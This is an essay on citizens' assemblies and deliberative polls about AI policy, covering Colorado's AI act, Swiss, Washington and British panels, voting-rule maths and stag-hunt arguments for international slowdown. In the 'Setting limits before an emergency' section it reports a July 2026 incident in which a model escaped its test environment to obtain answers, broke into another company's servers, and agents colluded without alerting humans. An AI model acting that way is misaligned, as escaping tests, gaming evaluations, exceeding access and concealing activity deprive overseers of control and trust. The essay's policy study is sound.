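Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll the lab held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which the state had passed in 2024. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The control groups had 273 and 67 members.

The act applied to AI that helped make important decisions about people, such as those about employment, housing or health care. It called these systems "high-risk", but the risk it mainly addressed was unfair treatment of individuals. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists the main duties of companies that used high-risk AI: guarding against discrimination, assessing the system's likely effects, and telling people before using it to make a decision about them. According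 to the Future of Privacy Forum, a person the system turned down could also demand reasons, correct errors in the data and, where feasible, appeal to a human.

The poll covered these consumer rights and the duties of companies. It did not cover generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, so it left out nearly all the systems discussed in debates about extinction. The lab's summary gives no results for individual proposals.

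The size of the groups limits what the poll can detect. On a question that divides people evenly, chance alone could produce a gap of about 9 percentage points between the final answers of the national participants and their controls, and about 18 points for the Colorado groups. The researchers can detect smaller effects by measuring how much each person's answer changed, but a modest effect in Colorado alone would still be hard to see.

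Colorado's legislature narrowed the act in 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the new law removed many provisions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged in court that April. The federal Justice Department had moved to join the case, and Governor Jared Polis had supported a ten-year national moratorium on state AI rules. Anyone who supported the whole 2024 act in the poll favored stricter rules than the law now in force. But a gap between participants and legislators would not prove that legislators cared less about the harm, because only legislators had to deal with a lawsuit and a hostile federal government.

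A University of Maryland survey gives some idea of what informed Americans think of this kind of rule. Respondents read arguments for and against each proposal but did not discuss them. Among respondents, 74% would make companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions about people, even though most found convincing the argument that forced disclosure would violate companies' privacy. Support was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats.

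### Twenty proposals from French-speaking Switzerland

The 40 members of EPFL's citizens' assembly in November 2025 wrote their own proposals, whereas deliberative polls measure opinions on proposals that somebody else has written. The assembly's remit was very broad, as the organisers wanted to hear members' concerns and expectations about AI and turn them into proposals for politicians and society.

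Members began with eight groups of issues and narrowed them to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. According to EPFL AI Center, their 20 proposals include:

- a new federal office for AI;
- a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses;
- a label for work made by humans, and stronger copyright;
- legislation on ethical use, with an independent body to audit compliance;
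- a task force against cybercrime.

The office, the levy and the audit body would all be new, so in these areas members wanted more regulation than Switzerland had. They also wanted to promote the technology through secure funding for AI research and easier access for everyone. The EPFL AI Center presents the proposals as a basis for future debate and doesn't mention any official response or any advance promise to respond.

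The remit left members free to raise extinction or loss of control. In the survey of the region that preceded the assembly, about 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals deals with this directly. The closest passage is in the preamble, where members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far it can make decisions by itself. They seem to have been thinking mainly of people becoming dependent on AI. The cybercrime task force addresses misuse, but not misuse on the scale of a pandemic or a war.

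The omission may be partly due to the programme. The listed subjects of the talks included the history of AI, its use of data and energy, digital sovereignty, and regulation, but not catastrophic risk, so members may have had little information on which to base a proposal about it. They may also have considered the risk but thought other matters more urgent, or more within Switzerland's power to change.

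The organisers had some interest in the outcome too. EPFL's AI centre helped pay for the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. The assembly went on to propose lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. But members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on an 11-point scale. They also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start, as the Norwegian participants did, but this assembly had no control group.

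### A county in Washington state

The assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had a much narrower task. After news reports about officials using ChatGPT, the county asked residents how its administration should use AI. In spring 2026, 29 randomly selected people worked on the question for about 40 hours over three weekends. The organisers had mailed 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address.

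Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with the help of AI, reports that members did not oppose using AI in principle. They recommended that AI never decide alone on matters that affect people's rights or benefits. They wanted the county to disclose which systems it uses and what they do, have independent reviewers check them for errors and bias, and test each new use in a pilot before expanding it. They also asked for training for county staff and strict conditions on the use of sensitive data.

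One witness, Al Hleileh, who runs the company Civic Marketplace, was struck by the members' questions. They asked whether a system could be wrong about a particular person, what would happen to their data if a supplier were sold, and who would be accountable for a decision on a permit. He thought members could ask such things freely because they had no budget or business relationship to protect. Supporters of sortition hope for this independence, though Hleileh is only one observer.

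The county council, which had agreed in advance to respond to the proposals, received the final report on 8 July 2026 and decides whether to carry them out. The members' first demand goes further than Colorado's 2024 act, which offered human review only on appeal and only where feasible. But Colorado's rules applied to companies in another state, so the comparison shows only that the residents wanted fairly strict rules. Neither the remit nor the main recommendations concerned extinction, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse.

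### The People's Panel at the AI Safety Summit

The panel that came closest to the subject of catastrophe was one of the smallest. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of the most advanced AI, including its possible misuse and loss of control. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public influence over technology, convened a People's Panel at the same time. The panel had 11 members, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. The Sortition Foundation selected them at random to reflect the country's diversity, including in how familiar people were with AI.

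Over four days, the members tried AI tools, spoke with experts, attended public events and watched the livestream of the summit. Their tasks were to summarise what they had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations. Members could therefore hear about extreme risks, but nobody asked them how much risk they would accept.

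The first recommendation of the People's Panel on AI was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The governments at the summit agreed to cooperate on safety but set up no such body, so the panel wanted stronger international control than the governments did. Three years later, the United Nations had only begun to build its own arrangements for governing AI (Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*).

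The government had not commissioned the panel and was not obliged to reply. In June 2026 an assembly of British organisations with a stake in AI was still recommending that the government create a standing citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

The table shows how far each panel's published agenda included catastrophic harm, meaning extinction, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse.

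| Panel | Subject | Catastrophic harm on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | AI in three public services | No |
| Meta forums, 2023 and 2024 | Behaviour of chatbots and agents | No |
| People's Panel, 2023 | AI in general, alongside the summit | In the summit's discussions, but not in the panel's tasks |
| Stanford and Colorado, 2025 | AI that makes decisions about people | No |
| Industry forum, 2025 | Development and use of agents | No; control over everyday tasks only |
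| EPFL, 2025 | AI in general | Open to members; the preamble asks for limits on AI autonomy |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | AI in county government | No |

### The missing panel on superintelligence

No randomly selected panel is known to have considered in 2026 whether companies should build superintelligence, whether governments should pause AI development, or how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a global citizens' assembly on the question. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear. Neither reports a verdict from an actual panel.

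Participants in earlier consultations were asked about AI risks or principles, but not for such a verdict. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to involve the public in technology decisions, asked Americans which AI risks concerned them most. Such a ranking shows which dangers people want to tackle first, but not how much of any danger they would tolerate.

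The project also worked with the AI company Anthropic that year to collect principles from roughly 1,000 Americans. Anthropic tested them in a model, which gave less biased answers in some areas. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from Claude and some outside experts but not from the public.

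Ordinary surveys have come closer to the question. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Both institutes campaign on AI safety, and none of the respondents deliberated.

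Experts have estimated risks that no panel has judged. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full study behind the 272 experts' estimates, reports that several risks still had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. It describes that level as unacceptable under most systems for governing risk. The study defines catastrophe much more broadly than extinction, but organisers could still have asked a panel whether a 10% chance was too high and what its members would give up to reduce it.

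### Why everyday safeguards do not settle the larger question

Nearly every panel wanted people to be able to check and correct what AI does. For example, a county can reverse a wrong permit decision and compensate the applicant, and a customer can refuse a payment that an AI agent proposes. These safeguards depend on people being around to notice and correct the mistake, so they would not work for a mistake that caused human extinction.

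Pilots have a similar limit, because they can reveal common errors but easily miss rare catastrophes. If Snohomish County tests permit software on 1,000 applications and the software gets 2% of them wrong, the county will find about 20 errors and can decide whether to continue. But if each release of a very powerful AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is still about a 90% chance that nothing will have gone wrong after 1,000 releases. A panel member who trusts pilots for permit software has no particular reason to trust them for such an AI system, and may not have thought about the difference.

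The panels also chose mostly safeguards that require little sacrifice. Pressing a button to approve a flight before an AI agent books it takes a few seconds, whereas halting the development of more capable AI might delay new medicines for years or give a rival country an advantage. One panel member might accept a 1% chance of extinction in return for cures for the main causes of death, while another would refuse a chance of 1 in 10,000. Both could vote for the approval button, so their votes wouldn't show how much risk each would accept. The same is true of votes for an off switch, which almost anybody would want if it had no drawbacks and always worked.

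Consent also matters. EPFL's members urged that everyone should remain free to use AI or not, and Colorado's act let consumers opt out of some uses of their data. People can avoid a bad chatbot by refusing to use AI, but refusing would not protect them from a disaster that kills everyone. Those who are relaxed about risks they can decline may be much stricter about one that others impose on them. They could also be more relaxed about extinction if it seems too remote to take seriously, as very small probabilities sometimes do.

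The growing enthusiasm in Norway, Switzerland and the Meta forums is an equally risky basis for predicting a bold verdict. Those participants learned about useful applications with modest dangers, which they may have exaggerated beforehand. At the Harvard talk on extinction, by contrast, Kestin and Soares found that estimates of the danger rose. In both cases people moved in the direction of most of what they had heard. A panel on superintelligence would hear about enormous benefits and dangers from experts who disagree about both, and its views on parole software would be little help in predicting its answer.

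## What powers an assembly could hold over dangerous technology

If a randomly selected panel voted to stop companies from building superintelligence, no government would have a legal duty to obey. How much a cautious panel can achieve depends on what powers it holds and how many members must agree to use them.

### From advice to a binding decision

Advice is the weakest power an assembly can hold and by far the most common. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression, for example, recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson's office and more openness about algorithmic decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the Canadian government introduced a bill that would have created a similar ombudsperson, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. It is hard to say how much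 the assemblies contributed to the bill.

A law can also require officials to respond. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has its own parliament, politicians must debate an assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any they reject, under a 2019 decree. The decree also lets a permanent council of 24 former assembly members choose the subjects new assemblies consider. This control over the agenda could be valuable for dangerous technologies, because officials sometimes avoid blame by never asking about a danger.

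An assembly with a referendum trigger can send a proposal straight to the voters. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 randomly selected citizens to consider a new voting system, and promised to hold a referendum on whatever they proposed. Their proposal won 57.7% of the vote in 2005, but failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%.

A veto lets a panel stop something but not start it. American federal grand juries have one. Each consists of 16 to 23 citizens from a randomly selected pool, and the government normally cannot charge anyone with a serious federal crime unless at least 12 jurors agree. If the jury refuses, the prosecutor can often try again with a new one. No panel chosen by lot is known to hold a legal veto over a technology.

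The strongest power an assembly could hold is to make binding decisions, as trial juries do. In public policy, the nearest examples depend on a politician's promise to follow the result. After a flood in 2016, the Polish city of Gdańsk asked about 60 residents how to prepare for heavy rain, and the mayor promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of them supported. South Korea's president made and kept a similar promise about the two half-built reactors.

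A binding decision can approve a dangerous project as well as refuse one, so only the veto favours caution by design. Suppose a parliament would approve 80% of risky projects, and an assembly would independently approve 80% too. If the assembly can veto projects that the parliament approves, only 64% will go ahead, even though the assembly is no more cautious than the parliament.

### How often governments follow recommendations

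A 2020 OECD report had data on what happened to the recommendations of 55 of nearly 300 panels. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. The true rates of implementation are probably lower, because organisers have more reason to record a success than a failure. Governments also choose most of the questions, and they tend to ask about things they are willing to do.

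Estimates of how many of an assembly's proposals were implemented can differ widely. France's climate assembly made 149 proposals in 2020, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for using randomly selected juries to oversee AI, puts the share implemented at over 60%. The French environmental news site Reporterre put it at about 10% in early 2021. The lower figure is earlier and excludes proposals the government had weakened. Members gave the government's use of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

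*Cherry-picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain, many of which did not select participants by lottery. Authorities were less likely to carry out proposals that cost a lot or challenged existing policy. A halt to the development of more capable AI would do both, so the OECD's average is a poor guide to its chances.

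### How the voting rule creates caution

Suppose each member of a 100-person panel independently votes to approve a technology with probability *p*. The table shows the panel's chance of approving it under three rules, calculated as it was earlier for Condorcet's theorem.

| Each member's chance of approving | Simple majority (51) | Two-thirds (67) | Three-quarters (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | under 0.1% | almost 0% |
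| 60% | 97% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 78% | 16% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 91% |

If each member has a 60% chance of voting to approve (*p* = 0.6), moving from a simple majority to a two-thirds rule cuts the chance of approval from 97% to 9%, even though no member has become more cautious. Comparing a panel with a parliament therefore requires checking that both used the same rule.

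The effect of a supermajority rule depends on which side needs the extra votes. Companies are allowed to develop more capable AI unless somebody stops them, so a panel on AI would probably vote on whether to recommend a halt. If each member favours a halt with probability 0.6, a simple majority will recommend it 97% of the time. Many panels require 70% support for any recommendation, which lowers the chance to about 2%. A supermajority rule favours whatever happens if the vote fails, which usually means that a new reactor isn't built but that AI development continues.

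Sometimes it is unclear what should happen when a vote fails. At Shin-Gori, 59.5% of the Korean panel wanted to finish the reactors. If a two-thirds majority had been required, the vote would have failed, and the government would have needed a rule about whether to complete or scrap a project that was more than a quarter built.

Real members do not vote independently, because they hear the same witnesses. Suppose that after the hearings, every member has a 0.5 chance of approving half the time and a 0.7 chance the other half. The average is still 0.6, but a simple majority now approves about 73% of the time and a two-thirds majority about 39%, which narrows the gap between the rules from 88 percentage points to 34.

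Repeated applications can also defeat a strict rule. If a company could take a refused project to a new panel, as a prosecutor can with a grand jury, and each panel had an independent 9% chance of approving it, the company would have a 61% chance of approval within ten attempts. A veto therefore needs a rule about when an applicant may reapply.

### A witness that rivals can trust

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed that development was moving too fast. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still cannot simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. The companies are therefore competing with each other while their countries also compete, and American companies and officials use the competition between countries as their main argument against binding rules.

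Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after the hare only for fear that someone else will do so first.

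In this comparison, the stag is AI that the world develops slowly enough to make safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. If the comparison holds, each side will cooperate without being forced to, provided it has enough evidence that the others are cooperating. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness that every side believes, and they propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, as the witness. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but evaluators who work for the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

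A slowdown can apply to some technologies and not others. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would speed up tools known to be safe, such as translation, and would shift computing power from the systems people understand least to these safer tools.

### Is it really a stag hunt?

The answer depends on how a country values winning alone. In a simple example, two countries can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. Any race can end in disaster, which leaves both countries with 0.

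| Believed chance that racing ends in disaster | Expected value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 11.99 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 9.6 | 91% |
| 50% | 6 | 38% |

The first two probabilities are the final median estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk. A leader who agrees with the sceptics gains by racing even if the rival is certain to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trustworthy witness would not help, because proof that the rival had slowed down would only confirm that the leader could get ahead by racing. With these payoffs, the race becomes a stag hunt once leaders put the chance of disaster above about 17%. Tang suggests that both countries could keep more of AI's benefits while slowing down. If that made slowing down together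 worth 11 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 8%.

The American president's public statements seem to describe something more like a prisoner's dilemma. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump told reporters in September (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). These could be bargaining positions, and a leader's view of the danger can change. For now, though, an assembly would have to persuade governments that winning alone is dangerous before it could reassure them about each other.

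Tang has also made an argument that fits the stag hunt less well. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), written eight days before the joint essay, points out that under voluntary pledges, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. It proposes shared rules like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. That treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so it relied on penalties as well as trust.

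Even in a true stag hunt, cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group. If a company with five rivals needs to be 91% sure that all of them will slow down, each rival must be about 98% likely to do so.

An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 17 Chinese members and 4 Americans, so the US government might not accept it as a neutral witness. Members from countries that punish dissent might not speak freely. Lay people also could not tell by themselves whether a company had secretly trained a stronger model, so they would depend on inspectors. The assembly could contribute most by choosing those inspectors, setting the thresholds they apply and hearing their reports in public.

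### Other plans for assemblies on AI

Landemore proposed a faster plan in August 2026, in three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would draft a statement of principles within months. Then people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the earlier text. The draft would serve as a fallback if time ran out.

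The first stage has some precedent. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But users are not a random sample, and the companies asking the questions and summarising the answers would be the ones that AI rules would restrict. Landemore concedes that such a document would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Using several models together would expose some disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all.

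The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that Connected by Data helps run, wants to link local assemblies with the United Nations' talks on AI. The plan would give citizens a regular channel into the talks but no vote. According to Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign launched a report in Geneva in July 2026 and later that month sent recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's summary, in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance without public participation will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

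A cheaper possibility is to use existing assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests a body that would pay other panels to take on questions about AI. For instance, a standing climate assembly could study AI's effects on the environment. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, likewise hoped to build on a permanent global assembly that organisers were then setting up for climate change. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes dividing the work among parallel juries on subjects such as safety and the economy, with another jury to settle conflicts between them.

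British organisations called for a standing national assembly in June 2026, the University of Edinburgh reported. Unlike a global assembly, it could get answers from a government with legal power over companies in Britain. Its permanent staff could also remember what ministers had promised an earlier panel.

### Setting limits before an emergency

None of these bodies would be suited to every decision. In *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026), Xiyue argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions kept within those limits. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. In an emergency, in Xiyue's view, officials should act, but within bounds that an assembly has helped to set in advance.

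In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, as Tang describes it, a model under test escaped its test environment to find the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents colluded, and none tried to alert a human. A citizens' panel could not have traced the intrusion as it happened, but a year earlier it could have decided that any company whose AI escaped a test must suspend similar tests and tell the government within a day. It could also have reviewed afterwards whether OpenAI and the officials had followed that rule.

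A limit expressed as a probability would be harder to apply. Suppose an assembly requires the government to halt any project with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. When experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100, whoever chooses the expert decides whether the project stops. The assembly would have to say whose estimate counts, or have specific events trigger the halt, as in the rule about escapes.

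### Speed and secrecy

AI may change faster than an assembly can reach a decision. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does more of the work. If recruiting, briefing and deliberating take nine months, a panel could end up judging systems that companies have already replaced. DemNext, which promotes assemblies, replies that deliberation may be a way to slow things down on purpose, just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe. This works only if companies have to wait for the assembly's decision. If they are allowed to carry on in the meantime, a slow panel helps those who want no decision. Setting limits in advance is a better solution, because the assembly can take its time over them before anything goes wrong.

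Some evidence is also too dangerous to share. Evaluators may learn how to steal a model or use it to make a weapon, and Xiyue warns that giving such details to an assembly could create new risks. American courts face a similar problem in spying cases, and since 1980 a federal law has let judges replace classified documents with summaries so that jurors can reach a verdict without security clearance. An assembly could also work from summaries, but whoever writes them would have as much influence as whoever writes a briefing book. Vetting the members instead would undermine the lottery, since people with foreign relatives or old convictions would be more likely to fail. A panel that decides how much risk to accept needs much less secret detail than one that investigates an incident.

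### Capture and accountability

Companies worth more than a trillion dollars could spend heavily to influence a panel of 100 people. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemNext, said on the podcast Denizen that members have no campaigns to fund, but companies could still offer them bribes or jobs, or put pressure on the staff. Organisers could keep members' names secret until the panel reports, ban them from working for affected companies for some years and draw a new panel for each decision. But the same permanent staff would serve every panel, so a company that won them over would not need to influence any members.

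Voters also cannot remove a jury that decides badly, though its defenders can answer that nobody elected the people who make these decisions now. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and objects that the public had no say in that trade-off. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. A panel chosen by lot can be representative if its members are selected carefully, and transparent if it publishes its evidence, votes and reasons. To be accountable, it needs an outside check, such as a parliament that can overrule it in a public vote or a second assembly that reviews its decisions. For the largest risks, such checks have to come before the decision, because nobody can be held to account after human extinction.

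### Enforcement across borders

A British assembly could persuade Parliament to restrict companies in Britain, but not in California or Beijing. If the work moved abroad, Britain would give up the benefits and still face most of the danger. Landemore accepts that no court could enforce a global constitution for AI. She compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. She acknowledges that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily. A catastrophe might also happen before an AI constitution had decades to gain similar weight.

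She also proposes practical penalties for countries that refuse to take part. They could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. This would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips, and much less on the United States, whose companies design the leading ones.

An assembly might have more influence if it strengthened a government that already wanted a treaty. A president who feared looking weak could justify signing by pointing to a verdict from citizens of both countries. The treaty would still need inspectors and penalties.

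### Competence and the case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratic control of existential risk. Everyone shares the danger, so a small group of specialists should not decide alone which risks to run. Diverse groups reason better about hard problems. And democracies have a built-in safeguard, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a disaster that could kill them. Cremer and Kemp therefore want policies for reducing existential risk to go through deliberative assemblies and then go to a wider group of citizens for approval.

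The evidence cited for the safeguard is that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, but this evidence comes from elected governments. One common explanation for the record on famine is that politicians fear voters and a free press, and assembly members do not stand for election. Fear of blame also protects least against the largest catastrophes, and moving power from parliament to a jury could weaken this safeguard further.

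Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. They argue that most voters know little about politics because learning takes effort and one vote hardly matters, that voters have little reason to correct biased beliefs, and that elections reward short-term policies. They think democracies handled COVID-19 badly and would have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier disease. They do not claim to know that another system would do better, but they conclude that justice should not require democracy in every case, so that societies can experiment with at least some alternatives.

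They also reject the usual appeals to the wisdom of crowds. They doubt that voters are right often enough about existential risk for Condorcet's theorem to help, and they note that large, diverse groups can outperform experts only if their members have some minimum competence.

These criticisms apply less to a jury than to an electorate. If each of the other voters is equally likely to vote either way, a juror on a panel of 101 has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. In an electorate of 10 million, the chance is about 1 in 4,000, and it is far lower when one side is clearly ahead. Jurors also get briefings, time and usually pay. They therefore have much more reason to learn than voters do, although a few weekends will not make them experts on AI.

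Porter and Gibbons define democracy as a system in which everyone has an equal vote. A jury with a binding veto would give its members more power than other citizens, so by this definition it is a step away from democracy. Such a jury may still be the kind of experiment they want to allow. But they expect little from reforms designed to cure democracies of short-term thinking, and advisory assemblies are such a reform.

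### Would the public accept the verdict?

Irish voters have approved some proposals that came out of assemblies and rejected others. In 2018, 66.4% voted to lift the constitutional ban on abortion after an assembly of 99 citizens had recommended change. In 2024, large majorities rejected two amendments on the family and care that followed from another assembly. The government had changed that assembly's wording, so the result only partly reflects what voters thought of its work.

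Experiments can separate the effect of using a panel from the effect of the policy itself. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 people in Belgium to react to hypothetical decisions. Political support tended to be higher when a government followed a panel's recommendations than when politicians decided without a panel. It was lower when the government consulted a panel and then ignored it. A government that doubts it could accept a halt to AI development therefore has a reason not to ask a panel about one, which is another argument for letting citizens set the agenda.

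People may also like assemblies because they expect to agree with them. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people in 15 European countries. Support was higher among those with less education, less confidence in their own political ability and more hostility to elites. In an experiment within the survey, support rose when people learned that their fellow citizens shared their opinions.

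A panel that recommended slowing AI down would probably have this advantage in the United States. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Since most people already agreed with the verdict, their accepting it would be little evidence that they respected the panel. A harder test would be a panel that studied the danger and voted to go ahead. Opponents would then have to accept a risk of death that 100 strangers had chosen for them, and no known experiment has tested whether they would.
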